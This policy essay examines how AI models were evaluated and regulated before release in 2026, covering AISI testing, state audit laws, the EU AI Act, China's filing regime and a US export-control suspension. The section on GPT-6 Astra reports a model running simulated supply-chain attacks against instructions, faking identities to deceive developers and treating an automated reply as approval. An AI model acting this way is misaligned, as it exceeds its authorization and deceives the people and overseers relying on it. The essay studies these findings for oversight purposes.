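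The pledges are weakest on whether anyone must act on a finding. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI's agreements cover what assessors may see and publish. Publication puts some pressure on a company, but far less than a veto would. The White House accord that both companies signed in September is also voluntary.

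### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated supply-chain attacks

On September 28, AISI published a worrying result about Astra, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The institute had tested whether a pre-release version would attack targets outside its assignment through supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra's tools returned, so it could not reach any real system.

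GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often sent a request for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply with instructions to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning included a statement that the reply was probably automated.

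OpenAI knew about the problem by launch day at the latest, because its system card of September 3 included AISI's main findings. The public could also have read about the attacks that day. The rates in the card are lower. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, which may explain the difference between 12 and 29.2 percent.

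But no one had to act on them. AISI could not delay the launch, and OpenAI's own framework didn't require a delay, because its thresholds don't cover this kind of behavior. OpenAI decided to go ahead based on its own judgment of all the evidence.

There is a reasonable case for that judgment. AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such attacks, and clearer instructions nearly eliminated the behavior. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked this out, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. AISI regarded this as the main limitation of its results. AISI still thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because models in earlier incidents had wrongly dismissed parts of the real world as simulated.

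OpenAI's presentation is harder to defend. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, pointed out that the launch announcement left out the independent findings. The announcement instead contrasted Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's own test of staying within the authorized target with GPT-5.6 Sol's poor one. On AISI's test, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers had to go to the long system card to learn that. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a problem that sounds similar to what AISI had found in its predecessor, and outsiders can't see why only the later result led to a delay.

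AISI also published its next result on an OpenAI model after launch, in December, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

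The finding did reach others who could use it. AISI had shared it with the Prime Minister before publication, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses and treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Warning others is probably the most useful thing a government evaluator without a veto can do with a bad result, though it leaves the work of adapting to the potential victims.

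### The audit laws in Illinois and California

In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

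The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law requires screening for conflicts of interest. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. Presumably the audit fee doesn't count, since the developer hires the auditor.

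According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer will be legally required to give an Illinois auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. An embedded evaluator has to negotiate for such access.

Law firms describe the audit's scope somewhat differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's obligations under the act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the act, says it covers the act's section on the developer's safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the test as whether the developer has "substantially complied," which leaves room for minor lapses.

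On any of these readings, the result of an audit depends heavily on what the developer has promised. If Heron's maker raised its limit from five successes to ten before the test, it could launch after seven successes and the auditor might find that it fully complied with the limit. An audit like this would catch the committee that approved a launch before the required repeat test, but it is much less suited to judging whether the limit was sensible.

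If an audit finds that a developer failed to comply, the report must describe the failure and make recommendations. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted version within 30 days, and the report also goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens can't sue under it. An adverse finding therefore reaches an official with legal powers, unlike AISI's finding on Astra. The finding doesn't stop a release by itself, and because the audit is annual, the model may already have been on sale for months.

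California chose a voluntary scheme for assessing AI. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and it takes effect in January. The law creates a category of "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. A California State Senate press release says the framework will require these organizations to have appropriate expertise. AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

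Since the scheme is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad assessment can choose not to request one. California's laws may do more to discipline the auditors than the developers. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a special commission with procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Some power of this kind seems essential, because customers learn little from an auditor's registration if no auditor is ever removed.

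Qualified people are also scarce. The report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concluded that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system. One of its many writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they make it harder to find an auditor with deep expertise and no ties to the companies.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

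A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in Heron. If the company quietly hires all five instead of one and publishes only the best report, its chance of getting a clean report rises from 20 percent to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent, assuming the evaluators err independently. The 20 endpoints posed the same problem, and registration is part of the solution here too. Evaluators and developers could register each evaluation before it starts, so that outsiders would notice if a report never appeared.

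Registration doesn't help if the company already knows which evaluators are lenient. Evaluators know that a harsh report may lose them the next contract or, for nonprofits, the next period of access. Even if nobody is corrupt, the lenient ones will get more work over time. European device makers likewise choose and pay their notified bodies.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer should have one or more qualified outsiders review its tests and risk reports and publish what they find. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure that they have funding and access. The standards would keep out the least competent evaluators, but a developer that can choose freely among qualified evaluators can still pick the most lenient one. A stronger remedy is to rate evaluators on their accuracy and have somebody other than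 the developer assign them.

Good evidence for this approach comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment alone may not explain all of the improvement.

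Rating AI evaluators would be harder, because nobody can check their results by measuring a model's dangerousness again with a better instrument. One option is to plant known flaws in a model or a set of test records and count how many each evaluator finds. Assignment also works less well when there are only a few specialized organizations. A random draw could assign biologists to test for deception, so the assigning body would have to draw within each specialty, where there may be only two or three candidates. An assigned evaluator also needs access from the developer, so assignment would have to come with a legal right to it, like the one Illinois gives its auditors.

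## Legal duties before release in the EU, US states and China

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal right to examine frontier models using evaluators it chooses. But developers don't need approval from the Commission to release a model in the EU, or from any official to release one in California or New York. China makes developers wait for a government decision before they offer a chatbot to the public, though its tests mostly concern what the chatbot says, not whether it has dangerous abilities.

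| | What the developer must assess | What it must file or publish | Who reads it | Must release wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control | A detailed report to the AI Office by launch, often with a public summary | The AI Office | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own method | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by launch | The public and the attorney general | No |
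| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | No |
| China | Mainly forbidden or harmful content, and the training data | Test results, test questions and blocked keywords | Provincial and national internet regulators | Yes |

### The EU's model report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm that arises from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a figure the Commission has been reviewing. The developer must notify the Commission of such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents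 and protect the model against theft, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code and Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code shows companies what the Commission expects, but signing it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

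Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing the ability to direct or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each of these, the company sets measurable levels of risk and explains which it considers acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. Anthropic, for example, has to define a level for cyberattacks, which its own scaling policy lacks. The company itself gives the approval, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

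What the Code adds to the companies' own policies is mainly a reader with legal powers. Before a model goes on the EU market, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office, which must contain:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
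- the relevant evaluation results, with the testing methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports by independent evaluators, or a justification for not using one
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months

This is much closer to a safety case than to a system card, and the AI Office gets it without redactions unless national security law requires them. The random samples are useful because they can reveal problems the company missed. Four of Heron's twenty attempts failed because the test network had crashed, and the company hadn't noticed. If it sent five of the twenty transcripts, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of those four would be about 72 percent. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

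The Code's weak point is its timing. A company must finalize its general safety framework at least two weeks before launch, but the AI Office may not receive the report on the model itself until launch day. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive 15 business days later, as long as the company immediately sends an interim report with its justification. The Code does not require the company to wait for a reply. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

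A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its justification, for instance by connecting it to powerful new tools, must complete a new assessment and update the report before it puts the change on the market. Heron's product team couldn't loosen a filter and rely on the old assessment.

### What the Commission can do with the report

The AI Office can ask a provider for documents and further information. If the answers aren't sufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. An alert from the Act's Scientific Panel can also lead to an evaluation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

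The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the highest level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging so that the provider can't track what the evaluators do. OpenAI's contracts with Apollo and METR give them considerably less access. When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they had a contract with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, would presumably struggle to qualify to evaluate Anthropic's models.

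If the Commission is dissatisfied, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request safeguards, provided that its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For that request, the text requires the measure to be necessary and appropriate but doesn't expressly require an evaluation first. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores either request. If the provider instead offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

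The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a large company, the maximum is about eleven days of revenue. A developer that expected to lose its lead by waiting a month might well prefer to pay the fine, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger deterrent. Fines are also slow to impose, since the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

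The closest the EU has to a veto over a release is the Commission's power to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market." The Commission can use this power only when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

It is less clear whether the Commission could use this power before a model goes on sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But LawAI's legal analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, says that the Act essentially covers models already on the EU market, and that its application to models in development or internal use is less certain. It mentions one view that a model intended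 for the EU must comply from the start of its development, but that enforcement must wait until launch. A developer could therefore challenge a pre-launch order by arguing that the Commission's procedural rules can't extend the Act. The Commission's position would be weaker still if the developer never planned to sell the model in the EU.

### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly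 confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a restriction or a formal evaluation of a frontier model. That isn't surprising after four months of enforcement, and it doesn't show that the Commission would hesitate in a serious case. But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and AISI needed five months to build a single test network. The unit could easily still be reading a Model Report when the developer launches its next model.

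Political pressure may also matter. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Researchers and civil-society groups, by contrast, urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A Commission official said that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

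### Conformity assessment of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a more formal procedure for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI products for certain sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and put the CE mark on it. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, and so do many AI components of products that already needed a notified body, such as medical devices.

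A program that sorts job applications will need a CE mark, but a general-purpose model will not, even if it can break into corporate networks. CE marking suits the job program better because the provider can check it against requirements for a known use, while customers will use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. Still, the program's provider will mostly certify its own product, and it won't have to send a regulator the kind of detailed report that a frontier developer writes.

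These rules aren't in force yet. Help Net Security reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models kept their earlier dates.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to have safety measures and a means of shutting a model down in place before training began, and to undergo annual outside audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum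 fine for a first violation would have been $20 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Brookings describes the law as favoring transparency and disclosure over control or limits on capability. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

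By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results, and stating how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, define what result is too dangerous, or let any official prevent a release. If Heron's maker had promised in its framework to repeat the test before launch and then skipped it, the attorney general could seek a penalty, but a broken promise would be hard to show if the company had promised only that its leaders would "consider" the results.

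The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

California does get some information about models before release, because large developers must send its emergency management office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But LawAI points out that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer that assesses risk less thoroughly has less to report. LawAI recommends replacing the summaries with quarterly risk reports and giving the office the power to compel records and examine the systems involved in an incident.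 Executive Order N-9-26 requires state agencies to recommend amendments to the law, particularly to its narrow definition of a reportable incident.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published the most substantial study of SB 53 so far, by Ziosi and colleagues. They think lawmakers face a dilemma, because early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules, by trusting companies to design their own precautions while the state checks their claims. They consider the law a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter." They think much depends on choices California has yet to make, such as which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be.

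This defense is reasonable for a law passed when the risks were mostly hypothetical. The writers acknowledge, however, that some of those risks have since led to documented incidents, including cases of AI models gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. A law that mainly gathers evidence is harder to defend once the evidence shows a need to act. It also gathers less evidence if the state can't check what companies report, and California has made the least progress on the "verify" part of "trust but verify".

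### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have decided after a release that the model should not have been released, but the state would not have reviewed models in advance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53.

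The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. A specialized office may read the frameworks more closely than an attorney general with many other duties. But registering doesn't mean that the state has approved a developer's models. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

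CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on laws that require developers to write and publish safety frameworks, and lists Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts alongside California and New York. Illinois adds an annual outside audit. Three states have enacted such laws, and none of them requires developers to wait for the state's response before release.

### China's security assessment and filing

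The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, decides whether a chatbot can be released to the Chinese public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The CAC has applied this requirement broadly to public chatbots. The rules don't cover research or internal use, so a Chinese company could have had an incident like the one at Hugging Face without needing to file.

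The developer first assesses its own model or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the provincial branch of the CAC, together with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling training data. Officials can also question the model through test accounts. If the provincial branch is satisfied, it passes the file to the CAC in Beijing for the final decision. In practice, the service can't open to the public until the CAC has accepted the filing.

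A technical standard from 2024 set out what the assessment should contain, and a national standard with a similar approach took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values," discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It sets numerical limits:

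- At least 90 percent of the answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of questions it ought to answer.
- When reviewers check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

The limit on unnecessary refusals prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Chance also matters much less than in Heron's twenty attempts. A model that answers 88 percent of all possible questions acceptably would reach 90 percent on 1,000 random questions only about 3 percent of the time. But the developer writes its own questions and can make them easy, so the officials' own questioning is an important check.

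The CAC has not published a time limit for the whole review, and companies generally have to plan for several months. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31, after the new rules had taken effect. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had accepted 346 services. An app built on a model that has already been through the review usually needs only a simpler registration with the CAC's provincial branch.

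No Western government has a comparable approval step for chatbots. However, the 31 risks do not include the ability to break into networks or help make biological weapons. The Chinese government's 2025 framework on AI safety discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding. The approval system has also applied mainly to services, so a developer could publish a model's weights for anyone to download without the same review.

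### Releasing Heron under all four regimes

Suppose Heron's maker is large enough to fall under all these laws, has signed the EU's Code and plans to launch on Monday, March 1, 2027. It also wants to offer Heron in China through a local service. Heron has crossed the company's threshold with seven successes in twenty attempts. The company openly reports this, adds filters that stop the attack in a repeat test, and wants to go ahead with the launch.

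In the EU, crossing the threshold doesn't rule out a release. The company must assess the risk again with the filters in place and account for the chance that somebody gets around them. If it finds the remaining risk acceptable, it can launch on March 1 with an interim report and, if the AI Office agrees that the company is acting in good faith, send the full report by March 22. If the AI Office doubts the filters after reading the report, it can demand access, test Heron with its own experts and have the Commission restrict the model, but customers will be using Heron in the meantime. To issue a faster interim order, the Commission would need initial evidence of a violation, and a skipped test would be better evidence than a disagreement about how good the filters are.

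In California and New York, the company publishes its summary by March 1 and releases the model. If its framework requires safeguards to pass a repeat test, the company has followed it. An official who thought the filters were much too weak could criticize them publicly but would have no obvious violation to pursue. Hiding the seven successes would get the company into more trouble than releasing a model capable of them.

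In China, Heron can't launch until the CAC accepts the filing, which might take until the summer. The seven successes would hardly affect its results on the standard tests. Heron would fail if 150 of its answers to 1,000 questions were unacceptable, even if all 150 were about politics and it couldn't break into anything. With only 50 unacceptable answers, it would pass that test despite being able to hack.

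None of these regimes fully protects the people within its borders. If the Commission withdrew Heron from the EU market in April, a criminal in another country could still use it against a hospital in Lyon. The withdrawal would protect the hospital only if the company also fixed or withdrew the model elsewhere. The company may well do so, since maintaining a separate version for Europe is expensive, but the Commission's power over the EU market doesn't guarantee it.

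## How the US government held back and cleared models in 2026

No US law required Anthropic to get permission before it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the government put export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. President Trump had signed an executive order on testing frontier models on June 2, but it gave officials no new power to stop a release. They instead used export law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries.

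### Executive Order 14409

In early May, the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of new models because of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware. By May 21, when Trump was due to sign an order, the plan had become a voluntary collaboration. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* recounts that he still called off the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. He later signed an order that gives the government 30 days with a model. The May 21 version allowed up to 90, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

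The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three parts:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model," after consulting several other officials.
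2. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. Developers and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners," not before public release, as news reports generally said. The release to partners may be much earlier. If Heron's maker plans to give Heron to banks and power companies on April 1 and to the public on June 1, the government's access could begin on March 2, three months before the public launch.

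The FDA also has 30 days to review a plan for a first human trial, but it can stop the trial during that time. The order doesn't require the government to issue a verdict after its 30 days, or the developer to wait for one. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This doesn't rule out the government blocking a model, because another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export control. Under a third clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA director about a designation couldn't sue on the basis of the order.

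The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation." Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction. But he said giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent," because the government could use it against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Anthropic welcomed the order.

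### A finished framework that the public can't read

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary part of this process, and they seem to have finished on time. A White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, thought it was unclear after that meeting whether the text was final, but CBS News still described it as finalized in September.

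Only participating companies get to see the details of the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to this arrangement. The public doesn't know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or disclose that one took place. As of early December, the White House does not appear to have released the framework's text.

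The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. Developers who knew the exact tasks could train their models to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government that knew them could learn which attacks the NSA worries about most. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as how long a review takes or whom a developer can complain to. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not.

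Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, also asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

Keeping the framework secret can also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its launch around them, while a small one might not find out that its model is covered until it has promised customers a date or published weights that it can't recall.

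Some companies have already used the process. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive." Nobody has to publish anything about the review, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed the model, its safeguards or the launch date.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of the next three weeks.

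| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to selected partners |
| June 12 | The government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends all access | The same |
| June 26 | Still suspended | The government approves its return for a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls |
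| July 1 | Anthropic restores access worldwide | Anthropic reports access restored and works with the government to add more partners |

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Its directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for Americans too. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

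Restricting foreigners' access is an odd remedy for weak safeguards, because an American criminal can exploit the same weakness. The directive shut out everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If Anthropic had already been verifying nationality, Fable 5 might have stayed available to 300 million Americans with the reported weakness unfixed.

The emphasis on who the users were may also explain why Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards. Its users were organizations that Anthropic and the government could identify individually.

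### The power behind the order

The Commerce Department controls exports of most civilian technology under a 2018 law. Anthropic calls the June 12 measure an "export control directive" and doesn't name the provision behind it, but two of its features resemble parts of export law. The rules treat giving certain technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export." The department can also send a single company a letter saying it needs a license, without first publishing a rule. It used such a letter in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China.

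It is much less certain that these rules cover a chatbot. Fable 5's users received answers from Anthropic's computers, not the model's weights. The department had generally held that letting a foreign customer use software remotely isn't an export unless the customer receives the software or controlled technology. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of the most powerful models' weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The government could argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a certain kind of cyberweapon, but it would be harder to argue this about every answer.

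Anthropic complied with the directive, and the government lifted it after 18 days, so the legal question remains open. A company in this position has few good ways to challenge the government quickly. It can ask a senior Commerce official to reconsider, but the restriction normally stays in force in the meantime, and the rules only require a decision within a "reasonable time." Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies usually use to sue federal agencies. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but that might take months, and few companies would want to keep their main product switched off for that long.

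The government can probably impose such controls again. Lifting them didn't change the law they were based on, and Anthropic doesn't mention any government promise not to reimpose them. If another researcher reported a more serious weakness in Fable 5, Commerce could send another notice the same day.

### What the evidence showed

Anthropic argues that the report did not justify much alarm. When the company repeated the work on other models, many less capable ones got the same results as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result. In Anthropic's view, the method only got past the filters within a deliberate safety margin, where they block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic had made this margin larger than in any earlier launch.

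Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests, which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answers instead. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong."

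The evidence that the old safeguards were already this strong comes from Anthropic's own tests and its description of CAISI's opinion. The company had a great deal to gain from showing that its product had been safe all along. If the safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the suspension had to last as long as it did.

The government's case was stronger on June 12 than it looks in hindsight. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. An official who learned that someone had bypassed them couldn't know that evening whether the method unlocked trivial abilities or nearly all of them. Anthropic, Amazon and the government took about two weeks to review the evidence. Some temporary restriction was defensible during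 that time, though restricting only cybersecurity requests might have been enough.

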